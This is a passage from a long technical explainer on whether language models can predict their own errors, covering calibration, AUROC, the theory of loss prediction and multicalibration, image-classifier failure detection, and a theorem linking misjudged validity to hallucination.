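# Can a language model tell where it will be wrong, and does knowing reduce hallucination?

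## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a prompt by producing text. When a model presents a plausible but false statement as true, researchers call it a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with a day and a month only if it knew. In three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

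The question has an answer, and Kalai could have supplied it. The three replies contradict one another, so at least two must be wrong. Could the model have identified this question as one it would get wrong? If a model can do that, does it then state fewer falsehoods?

Even if a model can tell where it will be wrong, it may not hallucinate less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides responses to a question with a single right answer into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Marking a question as one the model is likely to get wrong helps only if the model then abstains instead of giving a wrong answer, and it does harm when the model abstains instead of giving a right one. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless.

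### Answering, and judging the answer

Psychologists who study confidence separate two tasks. The first-order task is to answer a question about the world, such as naming a date, making a diagnosis or saying which of two lights was brighter. The second-order task is to judge whether that answer is right. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) present the second task as a four-cell table that crosses right and wrong answers with high and low confidence.

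Both tasks are classification, which means assigning an input to one of several classes. In the first task, the classes are the plausible replies to a question, such as the 366 possible birthdays, and the model produces one of them, even though it composes its reply rather than choosing from a list. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat generation as an implicit yes/no verdict on the validity of every candidate reply, and prove that mistakes in those verdicts set a minimum hallucination rate. The second-order task always has the same two classes, right and wrong, so researchers can score any model on any set of questions whose answers somebody can grade. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) does this by treating each question as a trial and measuring the model's confidence as the average log-probability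 it assigned to the tokens (word fragments) of its own answer.

The terms "hit" and "false alarm" are used in two opposite ways. In Fleming and Lau's table, a hit is high confidence in a right answer, and a false alarm is high confidence in a wrong one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) keeps that convention in a test where a model answers a direct question and then a yes/no question about its reply. An error detector is any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. In error detection, a hit is a wrong answer flagged as wrong, and a false alarm is a right answer flagged as wrong.

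Second-order performance depends on first-order performance. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who performs a two-choice task purely by chance. Half of the answers are right, but only by luck, so no amount of introspection could distinguish them from the wrong ones. Similarly, a model with no information about Kalai's birthday could judge every guess at it to be almost certainly wrong, and abstain, but it could not identify the one guess in 365 that is right. Adding questions about Einstein's birthday would make it easy to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a second-order score depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

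For this reason, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) argues that a system's second-order performance can't be judged good or poor without considering its first-order performance. Fleming and Lau prefer to account for this with meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, in the same units as d′, the measure of first-order performance. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that the confidence judgment uses all the evidence behind the answer, while a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is lost. However, meta-d′ assumes a choice between two options, which an open-ended question, such as a request for someone's birthday, does not provide.

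A model can make the second-order judgment before answering ("will I get this right?") or afterwards ("is this answer right?"). *CALIBER* (2026) expresses these as two conditional probabilities. Let x be the question, z the model's written reasoning, ŷ its answer, and c = 1 the event that the answer is correct. The early judgment estimates P(c = 1 | x), and the late one estimates P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ). If a model answers the same question ten times and is correct seven times, the right early confidence is 70%, while a perfect late judgment would give 100% to each of the seven correct answers and 0% to the other three.

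Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied both in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), calling them P(IK), for "I know", and P(True). *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after answering, on 1,800 samples in each domain. The confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and more predictive in nearly every setting, though generally by a modest margin. The earlier judgment is still useful because a system can use it to send a question to a search engine before the model starts working on an answer.

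### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good in two different ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

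Take four models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Confidence attached to the answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | yes | 0.50 |
| 90% on the 60 right answers, 80% on the 40 wrong ones | no | 1.00 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | yes | 0.81 |
| 80% on 75 answers (60 right), 0% on the other 25 (none right) | yes | 0.81 |

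The example of a model whose confidence is always 60% comes from Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't identify any of its errors. Fleming and Lau give the opposite example, a subject who is 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong. She is badly overconfident, but a cut-off at 85% would catch all her mistakes.

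The 90/30 model's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs, and the two are equal in 750. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. Anyone with a set of graded answers can relabel the 90% in Fleming and Lau's example as 100% and the 80% as 0%. Relabelling can't fix the constant 60%, because a score that is the same for every answer contains no information about which ones are wrong. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a score can identify errors.

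### Questions nobody can answer, and questions this model gets wrong

Some questions are unanswerable for everyone, such as who will win an election in 2060. Others have an answer, but a particular model gets it wrong. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, calls the missing knowledge "model-agnostic" in the first case and "model-specific" in the second. Kalai's birthday is a model-specific case. A simple way to tell the two apart is to try a different model. If the question is still unanswerable, the missing knowledge is model-agnostic.

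Many studies test models on unanswerable questions and are then cited as evidence of self-knowledge. The best-known dataset is SelfAware, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). It has 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 unanswerable ones, the latter collected from sites such as Quora. The unanswerable questions include matters of taste, philosophical puzzles and speculation about the future. Three human annotators identified them by reading the questions, without considering what any model could do, which suggests that identifying them takes no self-knowledge. Yet *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes SelfAware as a test of a model's self-knowledge and reports only the refusal rate on its unanswerable questions, which a model could raise to 100% by refusing everything. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), which studies models' awareness of their knowledge boundaries, also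 tests on SelfAware. After training with either of two versions of its method, Llama-3-8B abstains on about 99% of the unanswerable questions. That result is little evidence of whether the same model would make up an answer when asked for a fact it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested how well 18 models recognise defective questions and how well they recognise their own limits. Instead of labelling questions as too hard in advance, they took the answerable questions that each model failed and checked whether it had attributed the failure to its own limits or to the question. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run here from 0 to 100. On tasks that call for factual knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at recognising defective questions and 29.0 at recognising its own limits. Qwen3-8B,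 a small open model tested without its reasoning mode, scored 69.8 and 4.0. A good score on defective questions therefore does not guarantee a good score on the model's own errors, although Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both in reasoning tasks (82.5 and 86.6). The score for recognising one's own limits also does not fall when a model needlessly abstains on a question it could have answered, which would show up only in the separate accuracy figure.

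Even researchers who set out to draw this distinction find it hard to maintain. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) built a benchmark of 3,000 questions whose answers they describe as existing but out of the model's reach. But a quarter of the questions concern invented people, places and works, and another quarter ask for a value blacked out of a supplied document, so nobody with the same input could answer them correctly. The remaining half, which covers obscure facts and events after the model's training data ends, is much closer to the birthday example.

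### Signal, report and action

The phrase "the model knows that it doesn't know" can refer to any of three things. A model may have a *signal*, which is information about its own correctness contained in its internal activations, the probabilities it assigns, or the spread of its answers across repeated tries. It may *report* that signal, as a number or in words. And it may *act* on the signal, for instance by abstaining. In the birthday case, the spread of the answers was a signal, but DeepSeek-V3 neither reported it nor acted on it, although the prompt gave it the option to abstain.

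Şenol and colleagues borrow a related distinction from cognitive psychology between monitoring what one knows and acting on it. In August 2026 they measured both in 14 models. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged on only 28% of the questions, the second-lowest share, but its stated confidence was the second-best calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged on 86%, the highest share, and its calibration was in the middle of the group. Şenol and colleagues stress that 14 models is a small sample, but these two are enough to show that a benchmark of abstention cannot replace a benchmark of confidence.

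With confidence reports in particular, it is not always clear what the number refers to. Şenol and colleagues instructed models to give a confidence of 0 whenever they had not answered. Two Claude models mostly gave figures such as 0.95 after abstaining, which looks like confidence in the *decision to abstain*.

How much a model acts on its signal can depend on a line in the prompt. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 94.6% of the answerable questions in a medical test. Without a warning that some questions might call for "I don't know", it chose that option for only 8.6% of the questions where it was correct. The older GPT-4o did so for 3.7% of such questions without a warning and 44% to 52% with one. A warning adds no medical knowledge, so some of the shortfall probably came from failing to act on the signal rather than from the signal itself. This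 inference would not hold if the warning just made the model abstain more on all questions, which this measure cannot rule out.

A model's reports can also look like self-knowledge without drawing on its internal state. Yona and colleagues point out, for example, that a model could learn to hedge whenever a prompt mentions something rare.

### What "reliably" could mean

The loosest standard for a reliable error detector is a high AUROC. How high it must be depends on how many correct answers one is willing to discard. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 has to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still discards about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

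But the AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, and a user has to pick one. The 90/30 model and the 80/0 model in the table have the same AUROC, and both are calibrated. If each abstains on its low-confidence group, the 90/30 model avoids 35 of its 40 errors but gives up 15 right answers, while the 80/0 model avoids only 25 errors but gives up no right answers. The 90/30 model is then wrong on 10% of the answers it still gives (5% of all questions asked), and the 80/0 model on 20% (15% of all questions asked). A hospital might well prefer the first and a quiz app the second. So a more useful standard fixes the share of false alarms that people will tolerate and measures how many errors are missed. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against lost right answers for much the same reason.

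A still stricter standard requires the detector to do this on material unlike what it was built on. In the Anthropic study, models trained to predict P(IK) generalised only partly to new tasks, and their calibration there was poor. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to detect unanswerable questions. Probes trained on single questions failed to detect when a conversation had become answerable. Probes trained on conversations succeeded, but did no better than a classifier that only counts words. These probe results concern unanswerable questions, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own errors.

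"Unfamiliar" also has to mean unfamiliar to the detector, which is different from being strange to the model. Wholly strange material can be easier to flag. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, a simple baseline got Llama-3-8B to abstain on 78% of questions about made-up entities, but on only 50% of questions that contradict common sense.

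## Why a trained classifier has difficulty finding its own errors

An old argument suggests that a well-trained model contains little information that an error detector could use, because anything that could identify the model's mistakes could also correct them. The argument is strong for yes/no questions but much weaker for questions with many possible answers, such as a request for someone's birthday.

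### Reversing the flagged answers

Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 100 of them wrong. A detector flags 80 of the answers, of which 60 are wrong and 20 are right. Reversing all 80 would correct the 60 wrong answers but make the 20 right ones wrong. The total would fall from 100 errors to 60, made up of the 40 that the detector missed and the 20 new ones.

In general, reversing n answers of which a share e is wrong removes n(2e − 1) errors, so it helps whenever more than half of those answers are wrong. Suppose a classifier makes as few errors as any of its kind, and that kind includes classifiers with such reversals built in. Then no rule simple enough to build into a classifier of that kind can pick out a set of inputs on which most of its answers are wrong, because reversing those answers would produce a better classifier of the same kind. The classifier still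 makes errors, and someone with an answer key could identify each of them.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a weaker condition of the same type, called swap-optimality. A classifier is swap-optimal if no relabelling of its outputs would improve it. In the paper's example, replacing every "cat" in an image classifier's output with "dog" should not make the classifier better. A classifier can pass this test even if it often confuses the two animals. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier mistook 67 dogs for cats and 66 cats for dogs, its two most frequent mistakes. But it recognised 83.7% of the cats, so replacing "cat" with "dog" would have lost far more correct answers than it gained. The reversal argument extends the test from whole output classes to any region that a detector can pick out.

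The argument only rules out regions where most answers are wrong, and a detector can be useful without finding one. Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 yes/no questions, making 80 errors in a group of 200 (40%) and 8 errors in the other 800 (1%). Reversing its answers in the smaller group would raise the errors there from 80 to 120, so the classifier may well be the most accurate of its kind. Yet a detector that distinguishes the two groups has an AUROC of 0.89. Abstaining on the 200 would cut the error rate among the remaining answers from 8.8% to 1%, but would also withhold 120 right answers.

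When a question has many possible answers, it may be impossible to correct the errors even in a region full of them. If a detector reveals that Kalai's birthday is not 3 July, 364 other dates remain (leaving out 29 February). Suppose the 1,000 questions had all asked for birthdays, and the detector had flagged the same 80 answers. Replacing each flagged date with another at random would correct an average of 0.16 of the 60 errors and make all 20 right answers wrong. If the most likely date has a 5% chance of being right, the best possible guess is wrong 95% of the time. So a model could flag nearly all its wrong birthdays without being able to correct any of them, and the reversal argument does not rule out abstaining on them. The argument does apply in full to the yes/no question "Is Kalai's birthday 3 July?", because rejecting one answer leaves only the other.

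### Predicting one's own loss

In the example with groups of 200 and 800, the classifier gives answers without probabilities, which amounts to 91.2% confidence in every answer. If it had assigned 60% to the 200 and 99% to the 800, those probabilities would distinguish the groups without a separate detector. Gollakota and colleagues therefore start from a model that outputs probabilities and ask when a separate detector can improve on those probabilities.

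The model is a function p that gives each input x a probability p(x) that its correct label y is 1 ("yes") rather than 0 ("no"). A loss function measures how bad the predicted probability was, given the label. The squared loss, for example, is (y − p(x))². A loss is *proper* if predicting the true probability always gives the lowest expected loss. The squared loss is proper, and so is cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise when they learn to predict text.

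A *loss predictor* is an error detector that estimates the size of the loss on each input instead of labeling the output right or wrong. The model's own probabilities already provide such an estimate. If the model predicts p and that probability is correct, the label is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected squared loss is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is 0.16 at a prediction of 0.8 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Gollakota and colleagues call this estimate the self-entropy predictor and use it as the baseline. A loss predictor's *advantage* is the baseline's mean squared error in predicting the loss minus its own.

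How well a loss predictor can perform depends on the information it can access. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access and identify the kind of fault in the model that a predictor's advantage at each level would reveal.

| The loss predictor reads | Example | An advantage reveals a failure of |
|---|---|---|
| the prediction only | the model's own estimate, p(1 − p) | calibration |
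| the prediction and the input | a second network that sees the same X-ray | multicalibration |
| the prediction, the input and a representation of the input | a probe on the model's last layers, or features from another model | multicalibration over groups that the representation helps to pick out |

Multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup that a given class of functions can pick out. Each function c assigns a weight between −1 and 1 to each case, and the multicalibration error is the largest value of |E[(y − p)·c]| over the class, where E is the average over the data. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, a large value means the predictions for that group are too high or too low on average.

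The representation can come from inside the model or from elsewhere. A detector with enough computing power could work out the model's internal representation from the input, so access to it saves computation but adds no information. An outside source, such as a doctor's notes or a patient's history, may contain information that can't be computed from the X-ray.

### Why finding the errors means being able to fix them

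Suppose a bank's model gives every customer an 80% chance of repaying a loan. The customers fall into two groups of equal size, with true repayment rates of 90% and 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the customers do repay.

| | 90% group | 70% group |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model's own estimate of its squared loss | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual expected loss | 0.10 | 0.22 |
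| Expected loss after correcting the prediction | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A loss predictor that outputs 0.10 for one group and 0.22 for the other beats the model's own estimate of 0.16, with an advantage of 0.06², or 0.0036. But anyone with this loss predictor can also calculate the true rates. At a prediction of 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16 − 0.6(r − 0.8), where r is the true rate, so a loss of 0.10 implies that r is 0.9 and a loss of 0.22 implies that it is 0.7. Changing the predictions to these values lowers the average loss from 0.16 to 0.15. The model's own loss estimates are then correct in both groups, so the loss predictor no longer has an advantage.

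The correction leaves every verdict unchanged because repayment is the more likely outcome in both groups, so the reversal argument would not have revealed the fault. But the model's confidence now partly separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.66, up from 0.50.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Let A be the largest advantage that any loss predictor in some class achieves, and M the multicalibration error for a matching class of weight functions. Let A′ be the largest advantage in a slightly bigger class, which also contains mixtures of each loss predictor with the model's own estimate. Then

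½A ≤ M ≤ √A′.

If the class contains only the loss predictor from the loan example, the three values are 0.0018, 0.0036 and 0.06. The bounds are loose, but they guarantee that a large advantage implies a multicalibration failure, and that a large failure of the matching type implies an advantage.

The proof rests on an identity. For the squared loss it is

(y − p)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p).

The left side is the actual loss, and p(1 − p) is the model's own estimate of it. The remainder, (1 − 2p)(y − p), is the error in that estimate. It equals the error in the prediction, y − p, multiplied by a number that depends only on p. Every proper loss has an identity of this form, with a different function of p in place of 1 − 2p.

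Suppose a loss predictor beats the model's own estimate by an advantage of α, and let δ be the difference between the two estimates on each input. The predictor can only do better if its changes to the model's estimate tend to correct that estimate's errors. Specifically, the average of δ·(1 − 2p)(y − p) must be at least α/2. This makes δ·(1 − 2p) a weight function that correlates with y − p, and such a correlation is a multicalibration failure.

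The proof in the other direction starts from a δ for which this average is at least β. Adding βδ to the model's own estimate reduces its mean squared error by at least 2β² − β² = β², so the new estimate is a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². An earlier result by Hébert-Johnson and others completes the argument by showing how to use any multicalibration failure to reduce the squared loss of the model itself.

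The theorem limits how much a separate detector can improve on a good model's own probabilities. Those probabilities can still predict the model's errors. If a model assigns 55% to its answer on a question it gets right 55% of the time, that number predicts its errors there as well as anyone could with the same information.

### Second outputs, and a blind spot

Engineers sometimes give a network two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the expected loss. Gollakota and colleagues mention Segment Anything, a widely used model that outlines objects in images and also estimates how good each outline is. Their theorem implies that after such a network is trained on a classification task, either its loss output is hardly better than the estimate that follows from the prediction itself, or its prediction could be improved. In the second case, the difference between the two loss estimates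 shows where.

The second output can still be useful. During training, it may expose regions where the predictions need to improve, much as a discriminator network helps an image generator improve until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones. It can also help in tasks such as outlining objects, where the prediction may not come with an estimate of its own loss.

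The loan calculation also fails when p is 1/2, because the factor 1 − 2p is then zero and the squared loss is 1/4 whether the label is "yes" or "no". A model that answers 50% to every question therefore predicts its own loss perfectly, and no loss predictor can beat it, even if the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time. Every strictly proper loss has exactly one value of p at which this happens, so a model may not be multicalibrated even if no loss predictor has an advantage under one loss. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses for which this value differs.

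The researchers tested the correspondence on two public datasets, one on credit-card default and one on a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six types of classifier and measured the worst calibration error across subgroups defined by attributes such as occupation, education and gender, with 13 subgroups in the first dataset and 15 in the second. Then they trained four types of loss predictor, each of which saw both the input and the classifier's prediction. The loss predictors had a larger advantage when the calibration error in the worst subgroup was larger.

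For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, a neural loss predictor had a negligible advantage even within single subgroups, although it had the same number of hidden layers as the neural classifiers. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, its advantage grew with the subgroup's calibration error. The test was narrow, since it used only two tables of bank data and subgroups that the researchers chose in advance.

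### How the baseline held up in image classifiers

Researchers were building error detectors for image classifiers long before chatbots existed. These classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns scores for the possible classes into probabilities that add up to 1. The simplest detector uses the highest probability as the confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2016 that this separates right from wrong answers much better than chance. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compares this baseline with ensembles, Bayesian methods and scores computed from a network's internal features.

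Other researchers trained models to predict confidence instead. DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained networks with a separate confidence output. Corbière and colleagues (2019) added a module called ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Both methods closely resemble the networks with a loss-predicting output, so the theorem gives a reason to expect little from them when the classifier is well trained.

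*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared such methods on six image datasets, including versions with corrupted images and unfamiliar subclasses. It measured the error rate among the answers that remain after filtering, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The table gives some of the results for a convolutional network, an older type of image model, as errors per 1,000 answers.

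| Test images | Highest class probability | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 143 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of objects and animals) | 70.2 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 such classes) | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.22 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 5.04 | 33.8 |
| CAMELYON, with a shift in the data | 143 | 132 | 282 |

ConfidNet halved the errors on CAMELYON but more than doubled them on iWildCam. Its success on CAMELYON deserves some caution, because results there varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs instead of the usual five. They concluded that no method they tested beat the baseline across a realistic range of failures. They treated one method as another version of the baseline: averaging the class probabilities over many runs with parts of the network switched off.

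The baseline can score low because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers storing numbers with the usual 32 bits often round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. Switching to 64 bits raised the baseline's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. With 64 bits, the baseline's AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.96 across the six datasets and two types of network.

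Comparing methods by AUROC alone can also mislead when a method changes the classifier. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than averaging over many runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the combined system let fewer errors through.

More recent attempts have had similar problems. *ShiftGuard* combined confidence with a measure of how far an image's internal features lie from familiar ones. In the one run it reports, the combination detected errors less well than confidence alone. The distance measure carried some information about errors but ranked them less accurately than confidence did.

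These results are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm it. The studies compared rankings of answers, while the theorem concerns squared error in predicting a loss, and a detector could also lose to the baseline because it was poorly designed. The results do show that it has been hard in practice to beat this baseline, a number the classifier already produces.

### From image labels to language models

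Gollakota and colleagues prove their theorem for yes/no labels and note that many of the results extend to several classes. A language model produces free text, in which "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different outputs with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) partly address this difference in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If seven of ten samples mean "Paris", the model's confidence in "Paris" is 70%.

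Why should training on next-word prediction make this number accurate? Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could reduce its training loss by making its favourite answer slightly less likely in those cases. If such an adjustment is easy to learn, training should already have found it. Nakkiran and colleagues turn this intuition into a chain of three claims, which have different standing:

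- They prove that calibration in this sense is equivalent to the absence of any improvement from a certain family of adjustments.
- They assume that a base model, one trained only to predict text, has already made every adjustment that is easy to learn. Others have proved a weaker version of this claim.
- They argue that the adjustments are easy to learn when the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely each answer is to come out. For this they also prove a weaker version.

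The experiments support the chain as a whole. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated either.

But this calibration is measured over each whole dataset, as in the loan example before the correction. A model with 70% confidence in each of 200 answers could be right on 90 of the first 100 and 50 of the second, and it would still pass the test. The claim that a base model's confidence is the best error detector available to a network of its size is therefore an inference from the theorem, and it also assumes that training removes miscalibration within subgroups as well as overall.

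### When a detector can do better

Even if the inference is sound, a detector can outperform the model's own confidence if the detector has extra information or can use more computation, or if training has not fully minimized a proper loss on the data in question.

In the simplest case, extra information can reveal a classifier's errors. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a network trained on X-rays from many other hospitals. The network may have made the best possible use of the image, but the hospital also has the patient's history and the doctor's observations. A simple rule based on these could reveal where the network goes wrong. For a language model, a search engine could provide the extra information. A web page with Kalai's birthday on it would show that all three of DeepSeek-V3's guesses were wrong and supply the right answer.

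The information can simply be labelled examples that the model never saw. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained image classifiers on 80% of their training data and used the remaining 20% to train small networks to predict errors from the classifiers' internal features. After the first round of training, the advantage of these predictors barely grew on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of 196 car models, it grew substantially for ordinary classifiers but stayed small for ensembles of five networks. Correcting the classifiers' overall confidence did not remove the gain.

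The held-out images and the classifiers' imperfect fit to new data may each have helped, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Rabanser and Papernot also plot only changes from the first round, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the advantage was in absolute terms.

The role of computation follows from a theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). For almost every size n, a network with the lowest possible loss at that size is multicalibrated with respect to all networks of a smaller size k. The proof resembles the reversal argument. If a network of size k could find a serious failure, attaching it to the model would give a network of size n + k with a noticeably lower loss. The loss starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below 0, so such drops can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

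For detectors with 1,000 nodes and an allowed error of 0.1, there are at most 100,200 such sizes, a small number if modern networks can have many millions of nodes. The guarantee is still fairly weak, because a failure as large as the one in the loan example would be just within the allowed error. It also applies only to the best network of each size, which ordinary training may not find. Błasiok and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

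The theorem applies only to detectors smaller than the model, so a larger network, or the same network run many times, might find errors that a single run misses. Another inference from the theorem is that, for language models, reasoning about an answer after giving it, or comparing many sampled answers, could reveal errors that the model's initial confidence does not.

Sampling does not always count as extra computation in this sense. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, which showed that it had no firm answer, but its probabilities for the possible dates would have shown that too. But when a model reasons at length before answering, many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and the probability of reaching that answer may not be available from any single pass through the network. Sampling may then be the only practical way to estimate that probability.

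Extra computation also has to add information that the classifier's confidence doesn't already provide. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the idea that a classifier is likely to be wrong if its answer changes when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or compressed. Over 201 evaluations, this consistency score was on average worse than the highest class probability at detecting errors on clean images, in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

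They explain that an answer can change only if the gap between the two highest scores is small compared with how much the disturbance moves the scores. Since the original output already shows this gap, the extra runs can help only if the scores of wrong answers move more than those of right answers with the same gap. But among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

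Consistency did help when something had distorted the confidence itself. It outperformed the gap between the top two scores on images with added noise, but not on kinds of distortion absent from the data used to develop the detector. Its AUROC for separating normal images from ones an attacker had subtly altered was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the highest class probability. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the classifier was typically *more* confident about the altered images. A model at the minimum of its loss on ordinary images may be far from the minimum on images designed to fool it.

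The same problem arises without an attacker. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the highest class probability has an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions. Its AUROC is only 0.55 on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that researchers selected because an earlier classifier got them wrong. Other scores computed from the classifier's outputs do about as badly on ImageNet-A, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57. The theorem doesn't rule out a better detector for such images, but it doesn't provide one.

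Post-training is probably the most important exception for the assistants that people use. A base model is trained to minimise cross-entropy, a proper loss, but post-training often rewards answers instead, and a reward need not encourage accurate probabilities. Suppose that, on some set of questions, the most likely answer is right 60% of the time and the second most likely 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the model instead gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it does best by always giving the most likely answer, which averages 0.6 points, while varying its answers in proportion to the probabilities averages 0.52. After enough training on this reward, every sample would give the same answer, which implies 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

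Real post-training is more complicated, but the loss of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in post-trained models is consistent with this. If a model assigns 100% confidence both to answers that are right 60% of the time and to answers that are right 95% of the time, relabelling cannot separate them again. The model's internal activations may still distinguish them, and a probe could then predict errors much better than the model's own confidence does. By the same theorem, further training on a proper loss could then restore that distinction to the model's probabilities.

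## How misjudged validity turns into hallucination

A base model can have accurate probabilities and still make things up. If its training text contains no information about someone's birthday, the most accurate prediction gives every date an equal chance, and a model that writes by sampling from its predictions will name one of them. Kalai and colleagues generalise this into a theorem by treating generation as a series of implicit judgments about validity. They show that a model that closely imitates its training text must have an error rate at least about twice the rate at which those judgments are wrong.

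### A language model as a validity classifier

The theorem starts from a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. Every text belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors, and "I don't know" counts as valid. The sizes of these sets are |V| and |E|. The training text follows a probability distribution p and contains no errors. The trained model is a second distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to E.

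Kalai and colleagues then define a yes/no test. Half of the test items come from p, so they are valid, and the other half come from E, with every error equally likely. Nobody asks the model for its opinion. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The share of items that this cut-off misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

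err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong outputs than valid ones. In the version of the theorem that includes questions, it is the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong replies to any question. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model and its training text.

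If the cut-off misclassifies 15% of the test items and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 0.30 − 0.0055 − 0.01 = 0.2845, or about 28% of the questions.

### Why the bound holds

The cut-off can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an error, or it can reject a valid text.

Half of the test is spread evenly over |E| errors, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The cut-off accepts an error only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds more than twice its share of the test to the model's error rate.

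For the other kind, suppose that valid texts below the cut-off make up 30% of the training text and 15% of the test. If the model imitates the training text well, it also puts about 30% of its probability on texts below the cut-off. The valid texts among them can receive very little of this probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest has to go to errors.

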